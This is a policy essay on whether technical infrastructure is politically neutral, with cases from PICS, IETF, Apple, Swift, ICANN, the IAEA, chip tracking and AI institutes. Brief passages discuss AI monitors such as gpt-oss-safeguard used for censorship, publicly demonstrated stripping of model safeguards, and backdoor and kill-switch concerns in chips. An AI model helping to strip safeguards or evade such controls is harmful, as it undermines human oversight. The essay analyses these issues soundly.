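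Phil Archer was technical chief of ICRA, the successor to the leading rating organisation. In *Content Advisor*, he recalled that ICRA stopped producing PICS labels in July 2005 but had to devise a makeshift version when Microsoft unexpectedly kept its old filter. The W3C replaced PICS with another standard, POWDER, in 2009. By March 2011, Archer wrote, there were effectively no PICS labels left. Microsoft's newest browser still included the filter, which blocked nothing if parents allowed unlabelled pages and almost the entire web if they didn't.

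PICS did not become the worldwide instrument of censorship that Lessig had feared. In 1998 he wrote that his opposition had softened and acknowledged that he had not shown the standard would catch on. Censorship spread without PICS. Netsweeper, for example, sold its own categories and filter together, which supports Resnick's point that governments did not need a common format.

Netsweeper's business also fits Lessig's economic argument, because its Emirati customers did not have to find the sites they wanted to block. Lessig correctly predicted that somebody would sell ratings to governments that had not produced their own, though he was wrong about which product would make censorship cheap.

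### Refusing to design for wiretaps

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's basic protocols. In the late 1990s, as telephone calls began to move onto the internet, some engineers working on a protocol for internet telephony asked whether they should provide for wiretapping, which many countries required telephone switches to have built in.

In *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept* (1999), the IETF's steering group, the IESG, asked everyone involved about supporting wiretaps. It observed that adding a wiretap means adding a security hole, but it also asked whether another organisation would do the work if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF could make wiretaps more secure and easier to audit.

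Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss whether internet standards should support wiretapping, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Some said governments had no right to wiretap. Others said somebody would build the feature anyway, so the people who understood the technology should do it. Many spoke against it and very few spoke strongly for it, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

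In a policy numbered RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) announced that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it made standards. Its reasons were mostly technical and practical:

- Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so an international body is the wrong place to design features for them.
- A system that can admit a hidden listener cannot guarantee privacy, even when nobody is listening. People on an encrypted conference call, for example, could not know who else had received the keys.
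- Extra features make a protocol more complex, and complexity tends to create security flaws.
- Police could already intercept much unencrypted traffic with existing network functions, and the IETF saw no engineering solution for traffic that users had encrypted properly.

The IETF expressly took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong. Its participants disagreed, and a protocol cannot detect the morality of an act "on the wire". The IETF did observe that people tend to use an effective tool for whatever it does well, regardless of what its designers intended.

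This is close to neutrality of justification, since a supporter of police wiretaps could accept every reason on the list. The effects were less even, because people who wanted private calls got protocols without a standard listening point, while police forces and the companies that had to obey them needed to find another way to intercept calls.

Cisco, a maker of network equipment, published its own design for lawful interception in October 2004. Fred Baker was one of the document's three authors, as he told other network engineers in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (Baker, 2005). He had chaired the IETF when it refused to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards. The IETF's steering group added a note to Cisco's document explaining that such designs were a matter for individual vendors.

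Baker's two roles were consistent, because the 2000 policy had also asked anyone who built interception tools to describe them openly so that others could find flaws. Interception went ahead despite the refusal, but a company with government requirements to satisfy did the design work instead of a forum that anyone could join. Either decision would have helped some people and harmed others. If the IETF had agreed to the feature, outsiders would have had more say in its design, but manufacturers would probably have included it in more equipment, some of it sold in countries where no court supervises the police.

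### Mass monitoring as an attack

The IETF took a stronger position in 2014, after a year of revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its allies. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), published as RFC 7258, recorded the IETF's consensus that protocols should make indiscriminate, large-scale monitoring much more expensive or infeasible wherever possible. It requires designers to have a good answer if asked how they have considered such monitoring.

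Farrell and Tschofenig used "attack" in a technical sense to mean behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating, without their agreement, whatever the motive. An intelligence agency looking for terrorists, a company collecting data for profit and a criminal stealing passwords can all use the same techniques, so a protocol that let the agency in would also let in the criminal.

A person who trusts their own government could accept this argument, because no protocol can reserve an opening for that government alone. But a standard can treat all eavesdroppers alike and still favor the people they monitor. The IETF's definition puts the wishes of the people communicating first, and an official who believes that mass monitoring saves lives would dispute that priority. The French internet engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer called the document excellent and "100% political" (Bortzmeyer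 (2014), in *RFC 7258 : Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*).

Network operators have to monitor traffic to keep their networks running, and spam filters have to scan messages. Farrell and Tschofenig accepted such monitoring in the policy but warned that others could abuse the same mechanisms. They expected engineers to work out the right balance case by case.

### Questions about human rights

Three years later, a research group affiliated with the IETF proposed that engineers consider human rights the way they already considered privacy. *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280; ten Oever and Cath, 2017) opened with a sentence from an earlier IETF document: "The Internet isn't value-neutral, and neither is the IETF."

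They argued that the internet's original design had served free expression and association because it carried any content to anyone. As commerce grew, other values began to compete with that openness, and engineers could lose it by accident if nobody described and protected it. A technology that helps people speak freely may also expose their private lives, so they wanted engineers to document such conflicts between rights and weigh them openly.

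*Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024) updated the advice and presented it as a list of questions. One question is whether a protocol reveals to machines along the route what kind of content it carries. The guidelines advise designers to avoid adding such signals unless they clearly benefit users, and to document the human rights implications of any they add. PICS labels could be such signals, because a web server could send them ahead of the page itself. A designer who followed this advice in 1996 would have had to document what an internet provider or a government could do with the labels.

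The guidance is not binding, since it comes from the research group and is not an IETF standard, and it recommends no particular practice. Grover and ten Oever also warn that nobody can judge a protocol's effects from its design alone, because people may use it in ways its designers did not expect. For example, a reader of the PICS specification could have predicted worldwide censorship or a thriving market in parental advice, but neither happened.

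### Apple's plan to match photos

PICS was designed to work with any rule, whereas the system Apple announced in August 2021 was meant to enforce only one. It would check photos that American iPhone users were about to store in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple described the process in five steps.

1. Child-protection organisations supply digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Software called NeuralHash computes a fingerprint from a picture's visual features, so that a resized or slightly altered copy should still match.
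2. Apple encrypts the list of fingerprints and includes it in the iPhone's operating system.
3. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its fingerprint and compares it with the list. The cryptography hides the result from the phone, which attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a small copy of the photo.
4. Each matching voucher contains one share of a key. Apple cannot read any of the matches until an account has about 30 of them, because fewer shares do not reveal the key.
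5. An Apple employee then looks at the small copies. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the American clearing house for such cases.

The threshold of 30 matches protects people from being flagged because of accidental matches. If one innocent photo in a million matches by chance, someone with 10,000 photos would expect 0.01 false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is far below one in a trillion, the yearly limit Apple set for wrongly flagging an account.

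The threshold offers much less protection against a dishonest list. A fingerprint is a string of digits, so nobody can tell from it why it was put on the list, and the phone would treat a listed photo of a protest banner exactly like an abuse image. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that a government could make Apple add pictures it wanted to suppress, and that neither the phone nor its owner could detect the change. If Turkey added 30 photographs that circulate among people who commemorate the Armenian genocide, someone who had saved all 30 would reach the threshold without any false matches.

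As safeguards, Apple promised to use only fingerprints supplied independently by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments. It would install the same list on every iPhone and publish a short code so that users could confirm they had the standard list. Outside auditors could check that the list matched what the organisations had supplied. Apple also said that it would refuse any government request to add other images, and that its employees would notice if the matches did not show abuse.

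These safeguards answer part of the objection, because a government acting alone would have found it hard to add a picture secretly. But the published code let users check only that everyone had the same list, not what was on it. Two governments could cooperate, and a state in which Apple does a lot of business could threaten the company until it changed its policy and its instructions to employees. The remaining protection depended on people and institutions, because nothing in the matching software limited it to abuse images. Longo and Coeckelbergh's point about software that its owners constantly readjust also applies, since Apple could have replaced the list with any operating system update.

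Apple postponed its plan to scan for child abuse images in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later told a campaign group that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, which was essentially what its critics had argued. But child-protection groups lost a tool that could have found people who collect these images, so some of those people probably went undetected.

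### The price of imposing a rule

Lessig's objection to PICS and the critics' objection to Apple's plan share an economic argument. Suppose a rule is worth *B* to a government, the machinery to enforce it costs *F*, and writing and applying the particular rule costs *c*. The government gains from imposing the rule if *B* > *F* + *c*. If someone else has already built the machinery and will let the government use it, the condition becomes *B* > *c*.

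If machinery costs $50 million and a rule costs another $1 million, a government that values the rule at $10 million will impose it only if the machinery already exists. A government that values the rule at $500 million will impose it either way, and one that values it at $500,000 never will. Shared machinery matters most for governments in between, as Lessig said about Taiwan. Even if the builder has no view of any rule and treats all customers alike, more people will have to live under rules.

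These standards also make it easier to enforce rules that most people welcome, including those that protect children, and they can help individuals as well as governments. Whether they increase or reduce freedom overall depends on whom the difficulty had been holding back, which is why Resnick could accept the argument and still defend PICS. Even when a rule is easy to enforce, a court may forbid it, or customers may protest enough to stop it, as Apple's did.

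PICS still required people to label pages, which was a lot of work. Lessig recalled a common belief of the early internet that online speech would stay free because no computer could tell an obscene story from a sex education textbook. A monitor such as gpt-oss-safeguard can try to tell them apart by reading the text, so a ministry that writes a policy for it needs no labels from publishers or raters. The failure of PICS is therefore poor evidence that AI monitors will be equally harmless.

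These monitors may also cut the cost of enforcing crude rules more than that of enforcing careful ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions and conditions much worse when it received a whole policy at once. A ministry can cheaply ban the word "genocide" today, but it would still have to pay for much more work to exempt historians, journalists and people who quote a denial to refute it.

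### Standards that spread without extending control

An open standard does not necessarily strengthen censors, even if it is widely used. The Internet Protocol, which carries data between networks, is used everywhere and is open to any content. The important difference from PICS is that it has no place for a rule about what the content may be. Censors can still make some use of it. Grover and ten Oever point out that machines along the route can discriminate by the sender's or receiver's address, which the network generally needs to deliver the data.

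Language tags are a closer comparison with PICS, since they too are labels that anyone can attach to a text. Software uses them to identify a page's language, such as Greek or Turkish, and offer readers a version they understand. A government hostile to a minority language could use the tags to block pages, but they would give it little new information, because a computer can usually recognise a language from the words alone. Publishers also have a good reason to add language tags, because the tags bring in readers. They had less reason to add PICS labels, which filters mostly used to block access.

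Certificate transparency is a monitoring system that makes it easier to check on people in authority. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, but a dishonest or careless issuer could give a spy a false certificate for somebody else's site. Under this standard, certificates go into public logs that anyone can search, so the site's owner can discover the fraud. Farrell and Tschofenig cite it as monitoring that helps detect mass surveillance.

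The argument about price therefore applies most strongly to standards that give someone other than the user new information about what people are saying, or a convenient place to block it. A monitor that accepts any ministry's policy does both. A public log of every change to that policy would work more like certificate transparency, because a journalist could look up the day the ministry added a word to its list.

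## Who controls the infrastructure, and whom it strengthens

Whoever runs the monitor decides what it blocks, so a journalist who finds the ministry's new word in the log still cannot remove it. The same tool may therefore do good in one country and harm in another. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) argues that every technical advance in AI safety can likewise help or harm, depending on who uses it. Critch thinks no field produces results that are useful to humanity whoever receives them, though researchers who want to help humanity would like to find one.

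### Obedience, interpretability and truthfulness

Critch's examples are qualities most people would want in an AI. An obedient AI can help its user write code for an unsafe one. Interpretability tools, which let developers study what happens inside a model, may help them build more powerful models faster and so intensify a race between companies. A truthful AI will give correct answers to someone who is building something dangerous.

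These examples are mainly about speed and accidents. One reader suggested the example of a dictator who enforces their rule with an AI that accepts correction. This better fits the question of neutrality, because the AI works as intended and the harm comes entirely from whom it serves.

Critch also argues that safety research almost always brings powerful AI closer, because companies use any improvement in control to ship products sooner. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but a partly aligned one is useful enough to make money while still being unsafe, and most of the risk falls on other people. Suppose companies deploy ten systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. If research halves that chance and companies respond by deploying twenty, the overall risk stays at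 just under 10%.

The most direct reply beneath Critch's post accepted that an obedient AI could destroy the world, but called this a case where alignment had succeeded and things still went wrong. If uncontrolled AI is much more dangerous than AI that obeys the wrong people, research on obedience is probably worth doing, even if it speeds things up. The commenter thought Critch had presented one set of beliefs about the dangers as if it corrected a logical mistake.

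The two positions are closer than they look. Critch denies that safety research is always helpful, and the commenter claims only that it is likely to be. The commenter's estimate also depends on who will probably get the technology and what they will do with it, which are questions Critch wants researchers to consider. Even if the commenter is right, the research might not be neutral, because it could leave everyone better off than an uncontrolled AI would and still leave governments much stronger than their critics.

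Another reader proposed aligning AI with human flourishing instead of its user's wishes, so that a dictator would gain less from it. Critch liked the goal but replied that nobody could tell whether purely technical work served that goal without studying how people would use the results. A different commenter pointed out that philosophers have never agreed on what flourishing is, and that a powerful AI might make one generation's answer permanent. The proposal is not neutral, because it builds one contested view of the good life into the AI.

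Who holds a research result can matter as much as the result itself. One commenter praised public demonstrations of how easily people can strip the safeguards from an AI model. Another replied that the same technique would look much less benign if only a shady private company had it.

### How a neutral network came to cut off banks

Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the New York bank that became Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid taking sides between London and New York. It now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories.

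Swift calls itself neutral and says it has no authority to make decisions about sanctions, but it disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 because the European Union prohibited it from serving them. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it disconnected seven Russian institutions on 12 March 2022 and three Belarusian ones on 20 March. In a message that month, Swift (2022) listed these disconnections and described itself as a "politically neutral cooperative". It disconnected more institutions that June, and EU rules required further disconnections in 2025.

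In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use Swift as a main example of how governments can gain power from networks that others depend on. They start from the tendency of networks to concentrate around a few hubs. Each bank wants to join the system the others already use, so the largest one keeps growing and becomes very hard to leave. Nobody has to plan this, and the founders of Swift only wanted cheaper and safer messages. But a government with authority over the hub can read what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", and shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

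Swift's managers first saw a danger in 1992, when an international anti-money-laundering body asked for their records. They refused, comparing Swift to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. This demand was especially hard to resist because Swift kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years, Swift secretly gave the Treasury information on payments around the world.

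The second power was just as valuable. Iran's foreign minister made reconnecting to Swift a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, and many of the disconnected banks were back on the network in early 2016.

### Ukraine's request to ICANN

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the internet's domain names. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Ukrainian officials asked it to revoke Russia's country domains, including .ru. CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia's Domain to Be Revoked* reported that they also wanted to shut down servers in Moscow and St Petersburg that help computers look up names. They separately asked RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in the region, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

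ICANN refused Ukraine's request to pull Russian internet domains. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that "we maintain neutrality" and that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority", according to PC Gamer's *Russia won't be kicked off the internet for invading Ukraine*. For country domains, ICANN mainly checks requests from authorised people within the country concerned. In the letter, quoted in internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022), Marby explained that globally agreed policies did not let ICANN disconnect such domains on its own initiative. RIPE NCC's board also restated its neutrality.

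The liberal German Friedrich Naumann Foundation defended ICANN's refusal to take .ru offline but noted that it was not neutral in every sense, because it served the ideal of an open and free internet. A Ukrainian official might also say that keeping .ru online helped the Russian government reach foreign readers. The refusal was neutral in the same sense as Patten's town field, which any team may use on the same terms whatever the results.

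### Why one disconnected and the other refused

Put in order, the decisions of the two organisations suggest an explanation.

| Year | What was wanted | Legal pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Swift's records, for an anti-money-laundering body | None | Refused |
| After September 2001 | Swift's records, for the US Treasury | American subpoenas | Supplied |
| 2012 | Disconnection of Iranian banks | EU regulation, after American pressure | Disconnected |
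| 2014 | Disconnection of Russian banks | Political calls only | Not disconnected |
| 2018 | Disconnection of Iranian banks | Threat of American sanctions, against the EU's wishes | Some suspended |
| 2022 | Disconnection of Russian banks | EU regulation | Disconnected |
| 2022 | Removal of Russian domains by ICANN | None | Refused |

Swift behaved much like ICANN until a body with legal power over it gave an order. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the British government in particular pressed for Russian banks to be cut off. Swift answered that it was a "neutral global cooperative company" under Belgian law, as Banking Day recalled. In 2022 it cut off some Russian banks because an EU regulation required it to, not because of any change in its rules or technology. Ukraine had no such power over ICANN.

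In 2018, Swift suspended the Iranian banks even though no European law required it to and European governments opposed it. Swift describes the suspension as a regrettable step to protect the stability of the global financial system. Farrell and Newman attribute it to the threat of American sanctions. Both explanations may be right, since sanctions on Swift itself could have disrupted payments everywhere. Swift's stated reason doesn't depend on any view of Iran, so the suspension had neutrality of justification, but it still gave the US government what it wanted. A state can therefore control a network that is legally based in another country, if it can do the network enough harm.

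Technical means also matter, but they explain less. A bank that loses its Swift connection loses a central service with few comparable substitutes. ICANN maintains the top of a directory that other computers consult and copy. If it had removed .ru, Russian networks could have kept using an old copy, but many people outside Russia would have lost access to Russian sites. TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet* quotes Marby as saying that no single actor can control the internet or shut it down. That is true of the internet as a whole, but it does not show that ICANN was powerless over .ru.

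Formal governance explains little of Swift's behaviour. About 2,400 shareholders from across the world elect its 25 directors, and the central banks of eleven rich countries, all Western except Japan, oversee it. A wider forum, set up in 2012, included the central banks of Russia, China and Turkey. But it exists to share information about matters such as security, and a seat there gave Russia no veto over European law.

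ICANN's position depends partly on American restraint. It is a private corporation under California law, and until 2016 a contract gave the US government an implicit veto over its decisions. Farrell and Newman argue that the US government used the internet heavily for surveillance but avoided using it as a chokepoint, because it lacked suitable legal tools and believed that an open internet served its interests. In 2014 a federal court in Washington refused to let victims of attacks linked to Iran seize the country's domain, .ir, to collect damages. But nobody knows what ICANN would do if Congress ordered it to remove a country's domain.

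Farrell and Newman call their two case studies a test of plausibility, and two cases cannot establish a law about networks. But they published their theory before 2022, and the events of that year fit it well.

### Hosted and downloaded monitors

The same distinction applies to AI monitors. A government can download gpt-oss-safeguard and run it on its own computers, where OpenAI cannot see the answers being checked or withdraw the model. If the government instead sends every answer to a monitor on a vendor's servers, the vendor's home government might demand copies of those answers or order the vendor to stop serving the customer.

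Suppose the vendor is in Brussels and both Cyprus and Turkey use its servers. Cyprus is an EU member and votes on EU sanctions, while Turkey is not a member. Even if the monitor enforces both countries' rules with identical error rates, only Turkey risks being cut off by a decision in which it has no say. Some companies have fought governments over which uses of AI to permit, but the history of Swift suggests that a neutral company will usually obey a clear legal order.

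Downloading the software protects only customers with enough computers to run it. A country without large data centres may have to run its copy on a foreign company's machines, which creates a new hub. The country would also depend on others to write later corrections, and would miss any it didn't install. Downloading doesn't protect dissidents either, because foreign vendors can no longer restrain a ministry by cutting off its access.

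### What counted as nuclear

States can also run oversight jointly, so that no single state controls it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked this way since 1957. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the agency is supervised by a board of governors that now represents 35 countries.

The historian Gabrielle Hecht has shown that states fought over the agency's basic categories from the start. *An elemental force* (Hecht 2012) recounts that apartheid South Africa wanted a permanent seat on the first board because it needed new customers for its uranium and hoped to influence the market. It expected opposition to apartheid to stop it from winning an election. South Africa had uranium mines but no nuclear facilities (Macfarlane 2012, *Nuclear impacts*), so its claim to the seat, which succeeded, depended on counting mining as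 a nuclear activity.

About a decade later, the definition narrowed. The IAEA's 1968 inspection rules excluded mines and ore-processing plants from the main category of nuclear facility, and its 1972 rules excluded uranium ore from the materials they covered. South Africa was prominent among the countries that had lobbied for these exclusions, since by then it had other nuclear facilities and no longer needed its mines to count as nuclear. Producers could now sell processed ore, called yellowcake, much like any other commodity.

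The exclusion had reasonable grounds. Yellowcake must be converted and enriched before anyone can make a bomb from it, and inspectors who concentrate on those later stages have far fewer places to watch. The definition used to choose board members also need not match the one used to plan inspections. But Hecht's evidence of lobbying shows that technical convenience was not the only reason, and the exclusion had consequences. Records are poor, but most sources agree that Niger sold uranium to Libya, Pakistan and Iraq between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, including about 300 tons to Iraq in 1981.

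The label affected miners too. *Africa and the Nuclear World* (Hecht, 2009) compares France, whose atomic agency monitored its uranium mines as nuclear workplaces, with the United States, whose agency insisted for years that uranium mines were ordinary mines. At a French-run mine in Gabon, monitoring found that 56 workers had exceeded the radiation limit in December 1969. The manager then roughly tripled the limits, and by March 1970 no workers exceeded them, possibly without any change in the accuracy of the measuring instruments.

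An AI agreement would need categories of the same kind. If it covered only chips above a certain speed, a country that made slightly slower ones would benefit from keeping the threshold there, and buyers could connect many slower chips. Giving every state a vote on the definition would make it harder for one state to set the threshold alone, but it would not remove these interests.

### Iran and the inspectors since June 2025

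In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since. They have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA's most recent figure for Iran's most sensitive material is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is a short step from weapons grade and enough for perhaps ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month. They do not know exactly where one enrichment plant is, because they had planned their first visit for the day the bombing began.

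The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran replied in November that it remained committed to inspections but could not discuss resuming them while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. It also asked for assurances that information about its programme would stay confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for such information.

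The dispute reached the IAEA's board on 19 November, when inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and noted that the agency had lost track of the enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They added that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran for the interruption would be blaming the victim instead of the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

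Neither side's argument refutes the other's. Iran must still accept inspections it finds inconvenient, and monitoring matters most when a state has the strongest reason to hide something. But even an accurate inspection report may help an air force choose its targets, and one of the governments demanding access had bombed the sites and sits on the board that supervises the inspectors.

The underlying treaty also treats states unequally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries, including the United States, as nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. Israel never joined. Inspectors can measure uranium by the same standard everywhere they go, but the rules determine which countries' uranium they measure.

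Even a simple instrument leaves room for politics. Inspectors put seals on equipment to tell whether anyone has opened it, but diplomats and journalists have to decide what the person who broke a seal intended. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises*, an anthropological study of the agency, examines why broken seals in Iran came to stand for a broken promise, when Iran's removal of seals from research centrifuges in July 2004 had caused no comparable outcry.

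### What shared inspection achieved

The IAEA had some independence from its most powerful member because many states shared control of it. In early 2003 the US government was using documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger to help justify a war. Hecht recounts that when the agency's experts finally saw the documents, they proved within hours that the papers were forged. The finding did not prevent the invasion, but an inspectorate controlled by Washington would have found it much harder to announce publicly.

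It also gave rivals a common set of facts. Without an agency that belonged to neither side, each would have had only its own intelligence. The figure for how much enriched uranium Iran held before the June 2025 attacks comes from the agency's inspections, and the Western powers rely on that figure when they complain that nobody has been able to update it. Iran still accepts in principle that it must allow inspections.

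But inspectors cannot force their way in, and their presence did not protect the sites from attack. Shared control worked while Iran expected to benefit from cooperating, as it did when its banks returned to Swift in 2016. By late 2026 Iran faced threats of further bombing, and more accurate instruments or fairer representation on the board would not have changed its reasons for keeping inspectors out.

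### Checking where a chip is

Hardware checks on AI chips would give an overseer a similar kind of knowledge about computing power. American officials mainly want to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track such chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the draft: inspecting facilities, having companies attest to the chips' location, or making the chips respond to signals, or "pings", which would be the strictest method.

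A ping check can work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip and keeps the matching public key.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The server confirms the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies in *t* seconds is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. For a reply in 10 milliseconds, that is about 1,500 km. If a server in Singapore gets such a reply from a chip registered in Malaysia, the chip cannot be in mainland China, all of which is farther away. Passing the message through another computer doesn't help a smuggler, because that only adds delay.

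Although a fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, a reply after 30 milliseconds might come from a smuggled chip or from a Malaysian data centre with a slow connection. Honest owners in places with poor networks or no server nearby would therefore face more suspicion than owners in Singapore, even though the test treats every chip identically. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet, or extract its key and put the key in a machine that has stayed in Malaysia. The check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key and on what happens to owners whose chips do not reply.

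People with a stake in the outcome disagree about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could implement the tracking. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) repeats his remark that "they never put anything in writing". MIT Technology Review, which had interviewed Foster, asked Nvidia for confirmation and got no response. The physics of the check is simple, so the serious doubts are about security, cost and customers.

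In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding three export-control bills. The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The full defence bill had not appeared by 4 December, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

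### China's questions to Nvidia

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator gave no technical evidence at the time, and Chinese officials had a commercial reason to cast doubt on a foreign chip because China was building up its own chipmakers.

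The suspicion was reasonable even if the accusation was false. In Farrell and Newman's terms, a chip that only answers pings has a panopticon effect, because it lets somebody locate it. A chip that stops working unless it receives regular permission also has a chokepoint effect. A chip can have the first effect without the second, but buyers cannot easily tell which kind of sealed chip they have. If the manufacturer can replace the chip's basic software, it might also add the chokepoint after the sale.

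China would therefore find it hard to accept a location check that the United States alone controls, however accurately the check measured distance. The difficulty is who holds the power, as with the chip registry that Winner's argument about compulsory authority would cover. Chinese buyers who distrusted the check could switch to Chinese chips without one, and American officials would then know less than before.

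### Sharing the keys

Engineers could divide that power by building a chip that accepts new rules only when several states approve them. The chip would store a public key for each of *n* states and ignore any change signed by fewer than *k* of those states. Banks similarly require two officers to open a vault.

The choice of *k* involves a trade-off. Suppose five states hold keys and decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive rule and a 10% chance of refusing to approve an urgent security repair.

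| Signatures needed | Chance that an abusive rule passes | Chance that an urgent repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures looks best if foreign control and an unrepaired flaw are equally bad. A state that mainly fears foreign control would prefer five, because that gives it a veto, and a state that mainly fears an unrepaired flaw would prefer fewer. Choosing the number therefore involves judging how bad each mistake is relative to the other, as setting a monitor's threshold does.

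States do not decide independently, either. If three of the five are close allies, a three-signature rule lets them act together against the others, as the EU and the United States did through Swift in 2012. Requiring a fourth signature would prevent that, but it would also let any two states block a repair. The outcome depends heavily on which states receive keys, and states may work hard to get one, as South Africa did when it campaigned for a seat on the IAEA's board.

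Shared keys protect the rules only if the chip follows those rules. The company that designs the chip or the factory that makes it could leave a hidden way around the signatures. Each state would need its own experts to examine the design and take apart chips chosen at random. Nvidia would then have to show valuable secrets to people who might pass them to its competitors. Even then, a government could seize a data centre on its own territory and try to break the chips' protection, just as Iran can keep inspectors out.

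The states would also have to decide what each of them may learn. Several governments could run their own ping servers, so that none depended on another's report. But a list of the largest data centres would help anyone planning to bomb them, and Iran's experience would make a government reluctant to supply one. A coarse location check reveals less than an in-person inspection. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, that can show it is outside mainland China without revealing the building's address, which an inspector would need.

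## How governments have shaped AI testing and standards

Governments that cannot agree on shared inspection still test AI systems at home, and since 2025 some have given their testing bodies new priorities. These changes are a rough test of whether the oversight machinery is separate from the rules. If it is, a new government should be able to change the rules without changing the machinery.

### Two institutes change their names

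The US AI Safety Institute began under President Joe Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

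CAISI kept much of the old institute's work. It stayed within NIST and remained responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for dangers to national security. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The old institute had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for hacking and biological abilities in 2024.

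CAISI's other duties were new. It was to assess the AI systems of "adversaries", look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in them, and track international competition. It was also to resist foreign regulation that the US government considered burdensome and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. An agency with these duties can still measure a model accurately, but it has an interest in the results of comparisons between American and Chinese models.

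Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The two readings are compatible because the advocates were describing the tests CAISI would run on American models, while Carvao was describing what the government wanted the agency to achieve.

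Britain had made a similar change that February, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute had earlier counted bias as relevant to safety, but ministers announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. It continued to study cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The same party governed Britain before and after the announcement, so an institute's agenda can change without an election.

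### What a capability test holds fixed

Evaluators often test hacking ability by hiding a secret string of characters on a deliberately vulnerable computer. They give the model tools and a time limit, and the model passes if it retrieves the string. Officials appointed by Biden would score an attempt the same way as officials appointed by Trump.

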